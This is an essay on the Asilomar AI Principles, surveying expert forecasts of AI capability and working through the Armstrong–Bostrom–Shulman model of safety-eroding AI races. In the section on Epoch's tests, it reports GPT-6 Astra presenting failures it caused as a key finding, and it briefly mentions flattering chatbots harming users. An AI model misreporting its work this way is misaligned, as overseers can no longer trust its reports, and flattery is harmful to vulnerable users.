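# Capability caution and race avoidance in the development of general AI

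## What the Asilomar principles say about limits, races and shared benefit

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements about how people should develop and govern artificial intelligence. They came out of a January 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies. Most of the principles concern topics such as privacy, research funding and the use of AI in courts. Eight deal with how capable AI may become, how developers should behave when they compete, and who should gain from the result. Two of these eight, Capability Caution and Race Avoidance, raise the questions of how far AI can go and whether competitors can avoid trading safety for speed, which still recur in arguments about slowing AI down.

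### The conference and the drafting

The conference ran from 5 to 8 January, right after a workshop for researchers with grants from the institute. *Beneficial AI 2017*, by Conn (2017), one of the organisers, lists about 155 attendees. They included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun, and several people who ran or would later run competing AI companies, among them Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a talk. His group at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, had recently published work on technological races, and Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, his co-authors on an early model of an AI race, also attended. The name Asilomar recalls a February 1975 meeting at the same place, where about 140 scientists worked out the conditions for ending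 a voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA research (Blue and Hogan, *Getting democracy wrong*, 2024).

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), before the conference the organisers read existing reports on AI, compiled a long list of views and condensed it into draft principles, which they revised after surveying the attendees. At the conference, small groups reworked the drafts, in several cases producing competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then polled all the attendees on every version and kept only principles that at least 90 percent supported.

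A bar that high favours wording that almost nobody objects to, which probably explains why the text has so little detail. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, did not mind the lack of detail. He told Gizmodo that he hoped people would "interpret" the first principle, on "beneficial intelligence", "in many ways". In the institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the organisers described the whole list as "aspirational goals" and as material for discussion.

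### What the eight principles mean

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has 5,720 signatories. In Principle 19, Capability Caution, they agree to "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" because experts have reached no consensus. The principle does not mention general AI (AGI), which can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, or superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Signatories commit only to keeping open the question of whether AI will reach either level.

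In the institute's own commentary, *How Smart Can AI Get?*, Conn (2017) went further, taking the principle to mean that it is safer to assume no upper limit until evidence shows otherwise. Planners who keep the question open can still treat a low limit as one possibility among several, but those who assume no limit have to prepare for the extreme case, as the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy recommended when Conn interviewed him.

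Principle 20 describes advanced AI as a possible "profound change in the history of life on Earth" that deserves matching care and resources. Under principle 21, people must plan for AI risks and reduce them in proportion to their "expected impact", especially catastrophic risks and existential ones, which could kill humanity or permanently ruin its future. Expected impact usually means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so an unlikely disaster can still justify a lot of work if it is big enough.

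Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to a rapid rise in quality or numbers. In 2017, Gizmodo explained recursive self-improvement as an AI continually improving its own source code. In the broader sense that matters for today's debate, AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. The word "designed" may exclude a general-purpose model that researchers merely put to work on its successor. Even so, the drafters evidently took this danger seriously, since principles 21 and 22 are the only two of the eight in which they wrote "must" instead of "should".

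Under principle 5, Race Avoidance, teams that develop AI should "actively cooperate" so that none of them resorts to "corner-cutting on safety standards". Corner-cutting means dropping, shortening or weakening safety work to gain speed. A race is a competition in which arriving first is so valuable that each side gains by moving faster than is safe. The principle covers all teams, but it matters most for frontier developers, the companies or state projects that build the most capable systems of their time.

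Principle 5 does not require developers to slow down. Two firms that both kept up their testing would satisfy it at any speed. Later proposals would limit the speed of development. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* urged a pause, a complete but temporary stop to capability development, for the largest systems. A 2026 statement addressed pacing, which means slowing capability development without stopping it so that safety work can keep up.

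The remaining three principles are about who benefits. AI technologies should "benefit and empower as many people as possible" (principle 14), and the wealth they create should reach all of humanity (principle 15). Principle 23 applies only to superintelligence and is stricter, because it sets a condition on development itself. Developers should build superintelligence only to serve ethical ideals that many people share, and it should benefit "all humanity rather than one state or organization". Read literally, this would still allow a single company to build and own a superintelligence if it did so for everyone's benefit, and the principle does not specify who would judge that.

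### Two misreadings

Principle 19, "Capability Caution", warns against relying on a ceiling that physics, engineering or the nature of intelligence might place on AI. Because the name sounds like a call to be cautious about making AI more capable, some people read it as support for a capability limit, which is a ceiling that people impose on purpose, either on what AI can do or on compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run it). None of the 23 principles, including this one, would cap capability or compute.

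Even people who endorsed principle 19 mixed the two senses. Guruduth Banavar, then a vice president at IBM Research, told Conn that he wanted to avoid assuming upper limits "because I don't want artificial limits on how advanced AI can be". That does not follow, because someone who refuses to assume a natural limit may want an artificial one for that very reason. The Future of Life Institute later published the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

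Principle 18 causes a second confusion because its title is "AI Arms Race" but its text covers only "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons". Conn (2017) pointed this out in a footnote to *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, her article on the principle, and assigned races between companies to principle 5. Summaries still omit this restriction. The machine-generated summary in *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), from the policy database AGORA, mentions only "avoiding an AI arms race", and a glossary by the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab treats the arms race as harmful competition in general.

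No principle directly addresses governments that compete to be first to general AI. The word "teams" in principle 5 could include a state project, and a state that built superintelligence only for its own benefit would breach principle 23. Neither principle covers broader military or economic rivalry over AI.

### How the principles form one argument

The Asilomar principles are a list, with no explanation of how they connect. Principle 5 appears under research issues, principles 14 and 15 under ethics and values, and the rest of the eight under longer-term issues. Still, the eight fit together as a chain of reasoning. If nobody can assume an upper limit on AI's capabilities, then AI far beyond human ability remains possible and the stakes may be very large. Large stakes call for planning on the same scale, especially if self-improving systems could leave little time to correct mistakes.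 Planning and testing take time, so haste is dangerous. And a technology this consequential should not belong to whoever develops it first.

Most of the links drew objections from people who broadly supported the principles. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with principle 19 but told Conn that it bothered him because it seemed to suggest that superhuman general AI was close. He thought this distracted from job losses and from terrorists misusing AI. His complaint applies more to how people might use the principle than to its text, which gives no date. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Conn (2017), in *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History*, that one could substitute any society-changing technology for AI in principle 20, including the steam engine. He was right, so importance alone cannot justify special restraint; there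 must also be a reason to think that AI could go badly wrong if people hurry.

In *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017), Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called principle 21 too vague and offered a replacement. In his version, machines that can learn and plan as well as people across many real-world domains pose "enormous global accident risks" if mishandled. Building them therefore takes extraordinary care, and AI researchers should trust each other enough that nobody feels pressed to rush or cut corners. This wording explicitly links principle 21 to principle 5, which the published list never does.

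Soares also thought principle 21 used the wrong measure. He argued that attention should go where it does the most good, which may be to a smaller risk that people can reduce. The philosopher Patrick Lin had a related worry about the word "commensurate". If planners multiply a tiny probability, say 0.000001 percent, by a harm to everyone on Earth, the size of the harm can dominate the result and mislead them. Neither objection weakens the case for caution where the probability is substantial, but both make it hard to say how much planning principle 21 requires.

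Sharing the benefits of advanced AI could, in turn, weaken the motive to race. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene argued in Conn (2017), *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, that developers would race at the expense of safety only if they believed the benefits would go disproportionately to them. In Conn (2018), *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*, he said that some company or nation will get advanced AI first, and that principle 14 is a way of telling the winner in advance, "It's not yours." Greene's "only" is too strong, however. Conn also quoted Musk, who said that companies more or less have to race because a competitor who does so will crush them if they don't. A promise to share the winner's gains helps a company that fears losing only if it covers the losers too.

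### What the list leaves out

The principles do not specify a level of capability, amount of compute or test result at which "commensurate" planning or "strict" control would begin, so two developers can both accept principle 22 but disagree about whether it applies to anything they have built.

There is also no way to tell when someone has cut a corner. Principle 5 depends on "safety standards", but Gizmodo observed at the time that AI research had no formal safety regulations or standards. Without a baseline, a company that shortens its testing from six weeks to two can call the change efficiency. Weld's complaint about principle 18 also applies to principle 5. He thought principle 18 had no "operational form", because each side in a race can blame the other while insisting that it is not racing.

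The principles also lack enforcement. Gizmodo noted that a developer could violate them without consequence and that nobody had provided for updating them. When Conn asked the computer scientist Susan Craw about principle 5, she expected cooperation to be hard to police except through people accepting the principle. Lin was more hopeful about unenforced norms. He told Gizmodo that the United States observed the ban on anti-personnel landmines, although it had not joined the treaty, because breaking such a strong norm would hurt it politically. Gizmodo's reporter doubted that this would restrain a company with soaring profits. That doubt seems fair, because outsiders would first have to find out what the company was doing.

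### Early critics and California's endorsement

Bill Hibbard, who writes on AI safety and ethics and had attended the institute's 2015 conference, complained mainly about that last problem. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, refused to sign because the list did not oblige developers to tell the public what their advanced systems were for and how they worked. Without this requirement, he argued, people would have to trust "technology elites" to resolve the ambiguities in the text. He overlooked principle 4, which favours transparency among researchers and developers, but it would not have satisfied him because it leaves out the public.

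Hibbard also saw the gap around principle 18. He supported avoiding an arms race in weapons and thought that economic and political races in AI could do great harm too. He warned that principles 14 and 15, on shared benefit and prosperity, would allow the owners of AI to become enormously wealthy while people who lost their jobs received subsistence payments. He answered the objection that openness would deprive developers of their competitive advantage by arguing that the stakes mattered more. He added that governments could detect secret projects by their heavy use of processors, network bandwidth and electricity.

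Blue and Hogan object to the process more than the text. In their view, an invitation-only meeting let people with a financial interest in AI set the terms of public debate, and drew attention to speculative future dangers at the expense of harms AI was already doing. They are wrong that over 1,000 people attended and that Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the industry, was absent; the institute's caption to the group photograph includes her. But they are right that the wider public had no part in choosing the agenda or the wording, which is awkward for a document that appeals to the benefit of all humanity.

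The principles have come closest to official standing in California, where the state legislature passed a concurrent resolution in 2018 supporting all 23 as guiding values for AI development and policy. A concurrent resolution is a formal expression of opinion. The Senate approved it 39 to 0 on 30 August, according to Open States' *ACR 215* (2018). The Future of Life Institute welcomed the resolution in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) but acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

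Legislators introduced another resolution in 2023, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *ACR 96* (2023) called "virtually identical" to the earlier one. The committee's analysis repeated that the principles are not legally binding, and no organisation registered support or opposition. The Assembly adopted the resolution by 74 votes to 0 on 14 August. It then went to a Senate committee and, according to CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023), failed there, although AGORA lists it as enacted.

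## Why planners are told not to assume a ceiling on AI

Principle 19 gives one reason for not assuming a ceiling, which is that experts had reached no consensus on how capable AI could become. That reason is not enough on its own, because experts also disagree about many things that nobody plans for. A fuller argument adds two premises. The first is that confident claims that AI would stop short of some ability, or would need decades to reach it, have often been wrong. The second is that a society that wrongly assumes a ceiling loses more than one that prepares for very capable AI that never arrives. If all three premises hold, planners should prepare for very capable AI even if they consider it unlikely.

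### How far experts disagree

Experts now seem to disagree more about when AI will match people than about whether it will. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

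The forecasts behind those medians vary widely. An earlier paper on the same panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), attributed about half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts also fell far short of claims by the heads of AI companies that superintelligence was imminent. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, known for AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress, gave a wide range for the arrival of superintelligence, with a 10th percentile of 2027 and a 90th percentile of 2195, according to a reader's comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*.

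A headline such as "researchers expect AGI in year X" also depends on how analysts process the survey answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that respondents to a large repeated survey of AI researchers each gave three pairs of years and probabilities for a milestone. Analysts then had to fit a curve to each response and combine the curves, and both steps required judgement.

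Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of AGI. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI was here, according to Latent Space. Two months later, Mollick (2026) called Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. His test was whether it matched most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and he acknowledged that this left out most actual jobs. The forecasting panel's definition is much more demanding, which helps explain why informed people looking at similar systems can give dates for AGI that are decades apart.

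In a survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), 51 percent of the researchers who responded said that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI, and 24 percent disagreed. Someone can reject "inevitably" without believing in a ceiling, so probably fewer than 24 percent think AGI is out of reach. These results offer little support for a firm limit below human level. But predicting when AGI will arrive doesn't settle how far beyond it AI could go, and there is still no consensus on that question, just as there was none in 2017.

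### What it costs to be wrong

Some of the researchers Conn interviewed in 2017 treated uncertainty as a reason for caution. Stefano Ermon, of Stanford, pointed out that people a century ago could hardly have imagined the present, and concluded that it was better to play it safe. Yampolskiy compared AI safety with cryptography, where designers plan for the worst case by default. He said "we will still be in great shape" if AI turned out to be less capable than feared.

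That depends on what the preparation costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preparing costs 1 unit whether or not very capable AI arrives. If it does arrive, an unprepared society loses 100 and a prepared one loses 20. Call the probability of arrival p. Without preparation, the expected loss is 100p. With preparation, it is 1 + 20p. Preparing is the better choice when

1 + 20p < 100p, which means p > 1/80, or 1.25 percent.

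If very capable AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving, the unprepared society expects to lose 10 and the prepared one 3. At 1 percent, the expected losses are 1 and 1.2, so preparing is the worse choice. To justify doing nothing, a planner would have to be more than 98.75 percent sure that very capable AI will not arrive. Most people who doubt that it will arrive are probably not that sure.

The threshold is the cost of preparing divided by the loss that preparing prevents, so it rises quickly if preparation is expensive or works badly. If preparing cost 40 instead of 1, it would be worthwhile only above a probability of 50 percent. If it still cost 1 but cut the loss only from 100 to 95, the threshold would be 20 percent. The argument therefore supports low-cost, effective measures, such as testing and emergency planning, much more readily than a halt to development, which would need a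 separate argument.

Multiplying the forecasting panel's medians (80 percent and 25 percent) gives a rough estimate of a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, which is 16 times the threshold in the example. AGI might cause smaller losses than the example assumes, but if both losses were a tenth as large (10 and 2), the threshold would be 12.5 percent and preparing would still be worthwhile.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

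The same formula can justify almost anything if nobody limits the size of the imagined loss. If the unprepared society's loss rises from 100 to a billion and the other numbers stay the same, preparing becomes worthwhile at a probability of about one in a billion. The formula can then justify even contradictory precautions. One group could demand a permanent end to AI research because AI might destroy everything of value, while another could demand that governments build superintelligence as fast as possible because it might be the only way to stop a future plague that would do the same. Pascal's wager has the same defect, because an infinite reward would justify any finite sacrifice for belief in any god who might offer one.

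Lin's worry about tiny probabilities of enormous harm, which he raised about principle 21, fully applies here. To address it, whoever proposes a precaution should describe how the harm would come about, support its probability with evidence that does not depend on how bad the harm would be, and account for the precaution's own drawbacks and dangers. They can also check whether the decision would stay the same if the possible loss were much smaller. The decision above passed this test at a 20 percent chance, but it would fail at one in a billion.

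A literal belief in unlimited AI causes the opposite problem. No safeguard would work against a system that could do anything, so the prepared society would lose 100, just like the unprepared one, plus the 1 unit it spent on preparing. Conn's advice to assume no upper limit has this problem, as does Yampolskiy's advice to assume that AI will become "maximally capable". Cryptographers do assume a limit. Their attacker is very strong but cannot perform certain calculations in any practical amount of time, and the security of most modern encryption depends on that assumption. AI planners similarly need to assume a level of capability that is high enough to worry about and specific enough for engineers to test safeguards against.

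### Forecasts that were too slow

The premise about past claims is the easiest of the three to check. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

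Todd joined the forecasting panel in August 2025 and expected faster AI progress than most of its members did. He predicted that AI would score 32 percent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, and 97 percent in 2030. Models had already reached 40 percent by the end of 2025, and 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23 percent by the end of 2026, but models scored 53 percent at the end of 2025.

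A more recent miss concerned the length of software tasks AI can complete, which the organisation METR measures by how long the tasks take a human expert. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what length of task AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

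Forecasters made their biggest mistakes about mathematics research. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey about when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054. In 2025 the forecasting panel's median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. Todd gave a 7 percent chance of this happening by December 2027. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

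In September 2026 OpenAI released an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. The conjecture, which dates from 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given number can stray from a standard estimate. On the same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

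Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step of an argument. The next day, independent mathematicians reported that several proof-checking programs had confirmed every step. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore strong evidence about what an expert working with AI can do, but weaker evidence about what AI can do without guidance.

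Most of these errors were about timing. A researcher who expected AI to solve a Millennium problem in 2054 did not think AI would hit a ceiling below that level. Still, the median researcher was off by about 28 years on a milestone that was less than two years away. People who misjudge the next advance by that much are unlikely to know where AI's ceiling is.

Claims about permanent limits are harder to score fairly. A claim that AI will never do something can be disproven but never confirmed, so the settled claims would all be failures even if most claims of this kind were correct. Forecasts with deadlines are better evidence because they can overestimate or underestimate progress.

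### Forecasts that were too fast

Some of the best-known AI forecasts overestimated progress. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, of which its editors had settled five by September. Only one came true, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Musk wrongly predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei that it would be writing 90 percent of code that year, and Altman that AI agents would join the workforce.

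The fourth, older failure dates from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. He has since admitted that he was wrong, according to Bolt (2026) in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*. If medical schools had followed his advice, hospitals would probably be short of radiologists today.

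The success rate of one in five is less damning than it looks, because the editors chose the most attention-grabbing predictions, which tend to have short deadlines. In a broader comparison, Todd found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. He also cited an estimate that events had moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in AI 2027, a scenario many readers had considered extreme.

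Some forecasters were nearly right about AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared one group's median predictions with the year-end results. The group predicted 40 percent on FrontierMath, and the best score was 40.7 percent. It predicted 60 percent on simple computer-use tasks, where the result was 72.6 percent, and its prediction for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low. Forecasting a year ahead from recent trends is evidently possible, at least for benchmarks, but those trends are a much weaker basis for claims that AI's capabilities will be high or low in 2050.

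The forecasts mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests and overestimated how quickly it would affect jobs, though Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. The gap between AI's test performance and its economic effects is a reasonable starting point for arguing that AI faces real limits.

### The case for real limits

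AI's capabilities must have some upper limit, because computers run on matter and energy, but developers could run short of chips, electricity or money well before AI reached it. Training more capable models has required rapidly growing supplies of chips and electricity, and no industry can multiply its inputs every year indefinitely. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* expected AI's electricity use to grow to roughly seven times its level at the time. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, and investors have to believe that the next model will repay them.

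Data may be a tighter constraint. Much of what AI models can do comes from training on internet text, and developers can't repeat that gain once they have used most of the good text. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in slides for the World Bank, "Learning from the internet is over." He argued that AI now has to learn by doing, which takes longer because people must first put it to work in the real world. His example was self-driving cars, which took decades.

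These are good reasons to expect progress to slow at some point, but they do not show where. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics permits human-level intelligence on very little power. There is also no known reason to think evolution reached the maximum possible intelligence. A shortage of chips could delay superintelligence by many years without ruling it out.

Cost could limit progress sooner. The philosopher Toby Ord has written a series of articles, listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, on whether recent gains are becoming too expensive to sustain. One concerns the inefficiency of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Another presents evidence that recent gains came mostly from letting models compute for longer on each question. A company pays for training once, but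 pays for the extra computation every time someone uses the model. If each improvement multiplies that bill, a system might be able to do a job but cost more than the person who does it now. Under the forecasting panel's definition, a system that cost more than five times as much would not count as AGI.

The overall trend shows little sign of a plateau so far. Todd noted that progress had sped up after 2024, and that he had been wrong partly because he expected it to return to the older, slower rate. Benchmark curves are poor evidence of a plateau, since every score has to flatten as it nears 100 percent. They can also hide progress at low scores. Todd had not fully appreciated that, on the kind of curve these scores follow, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20.

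Extrapolating upwards is not much safer than assuming a ceiling. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) try to predict when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They had relied on METR's estimates of how long a task AI can complete, but they now call the method's weaknesses huge. Nobody knows what task length corresponds to that point, or whether any finite length does, and people strongly disagree about whether the trend will accelerate. Even so, their forecast had moved slightly earlier.

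Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their argument more on society than on the technology. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", they distinguish between AI methods, the products built on them, and people's adoption of those products, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. In his slides, Narayanan compares AI with electricity, which factory owners could exploit fully only after they had reorganised their work. By his figures, about 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. He put the resulting gain in labour productivity at less than one percentage point.

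They also distrust predictions that infer a technology's effects directly from its abilities. In a later guide on their site, AI as Normal Technology, they observed that AI-driven election manipulation, which many people had expected soon, had not happened. Meanwhile, most observers had failed to foresee that flattering chatbots would harm some users' mental health.

Their argument about adoption seems largely right, although use has grown somewhat faster than expected. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 percent. But principle 19 is about AI's capabilities, and slow adoption limits its effects. Slow adoption would give governments time to respond to job losses, because those require many employers to change how they work. It offers less protection against a single attacker with a capable model,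 or against a company that uses AI internally to build its successor.

Weaknesses in the models themselves are more direct evidence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested leading models on work its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of their work if a person had submitted it.

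The errors were often errors of judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 studied many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a graph too cluttered to read easily. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results.

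A model can score above 90 percent on FrontierMath and still be unfit to do a researcher's job unaided. It is less clear whether this limit will last. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. The staff now partly automate that step, and Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen with more tasks.

### How much confidence the principle allows

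Principle 19 permits a planner to find all of this persuasive. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, says they consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea. A planner could be 90 percent sure that they are right and still comply with the principle, as long as the planner doesn't treat 90 percent as certainty. The remaining 10 percent is eight times the threshold in the worked example, so the planner should still pay for cheap and effective preparation.

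Capability caution applies equally to someone who is convinced that AI has no ceiling, or that superintelligence is a few years away. That person is also making a strong assumption about upper limits, and the lack of consensus does not support it. Planning for very capable AI means having tested safeguards and a workable response in case it comes. It does not require anyone to treat such AI as certain, for instance by closing a radiology course.

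## How a race erodes safety in the basic model

Safeguards take time to build and test, and a developer that takes the time may lose to one that doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this risk. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning. The Future of Humanity Institute issued the paper as a technical report, and *AI and Society* published a journal version in 2016.

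### The rules of the game

The model has n teams. Each team's capability c is random and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. Each team then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so adding safety lowers the score by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds the AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

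A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much a team loses when a rival succeeds instead of it. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

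The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 0.1, the strongest possible team leads the weakest by only 0.1, and the weakest can close that gap by giving up a tenth of its safety. If µ is 10, a team that drops every precaution makes up only a tenth of the largest possible gap.

The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. They might get there gradually, with one team cutting its safety a little and the others responding with their own cuts, until no team would gain by cutting further.

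### When no team knows its own strength

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when research groups knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams are then in the same position, so they pick the same s and each wins with probability 1/n.

Now one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its score rises by ε, and its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. The winner expects to get s and a loser expects s(1 − e), so winning is worth se more than losing. The cut therefore gains the team ε × se/µ. It also has a cost, because the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its project is now riskier by ε. That costs it ε/n. At equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

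se/µ = 1/n, which means s = µ/(en).

Since s cannot exceed 1, the teams choose complete safety whenever µ is at least en. Below that, the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams each choose 1/5, and the risk is 80 percent. A team with a one-in-five chance of winning has less reason to worry about the safety of its own project, since it probably won't win, but it gains as much from a given cut in safety as it would in a two-team race.

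### When teams know more

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', it can adjust its safety to its strength. A team with capability x is stronger than all the others with probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. Weighing the gain from a small cut against the added risk, as before, gives

s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

Weak teams take the biggest risks. With two teams and e = 1, a team with capability 0.5 chooses a safety level of only 0.25, while a team with capability 2 chooses complete safety. A weak team rarely wins, so it has little to lose by cutting safety, and somewhat stronger teams then have to cut theirs to stay ahead. The strongest team still wins, so the danger is greatest when every team happens to be weak. Over all possible capabilities, the average probability of disaster is

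1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ is below en − e + 1, and

(en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, all that matters is the gap between the two strongest teams, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then expect about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. Overtaking stops being worthwhile once s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses exactly that level, or 1 if the gap is larger than e. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can afford a safety level of only 0.3. At e = 0.5 it can afford 0.6. The danger now comes from close contests, and the average probability of disaster is

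1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is below e, and

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

### What raises and lowers the danger

These formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

| Teams (n) | Range of skill (µ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
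| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Nobody has measured µ or e for real AI companies, so the percentages describe the model and are not forecasts. The direction of each effect is more useful than its size.

Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. At e = 0.5 and µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent. At µ = 5, the same change lowers it from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

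Increasing µ, the role of skill, always lowers the risk. With two ignorant teams and e = 1, doubling µ from 1 to 2 eliminates it. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little to change µ, which depends mostly on the technology, except favour lines of research in which recklessness brings little advantage.

They thought people had more influence over enmity, for instance by building trust, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Sharing the winner's gains would also reduce it. Lower enmity always reduces the risk in the model, but sometimes only modestly. With two teams that know only their own capabilities and µ = 1, halving e from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk only from 67 to 56 percent. Even at e = 0.1, the risk is 39 percent, because very weak teams still have almost nothing to lose by cutting safety, which puts pressure on stronger teams to do the same.

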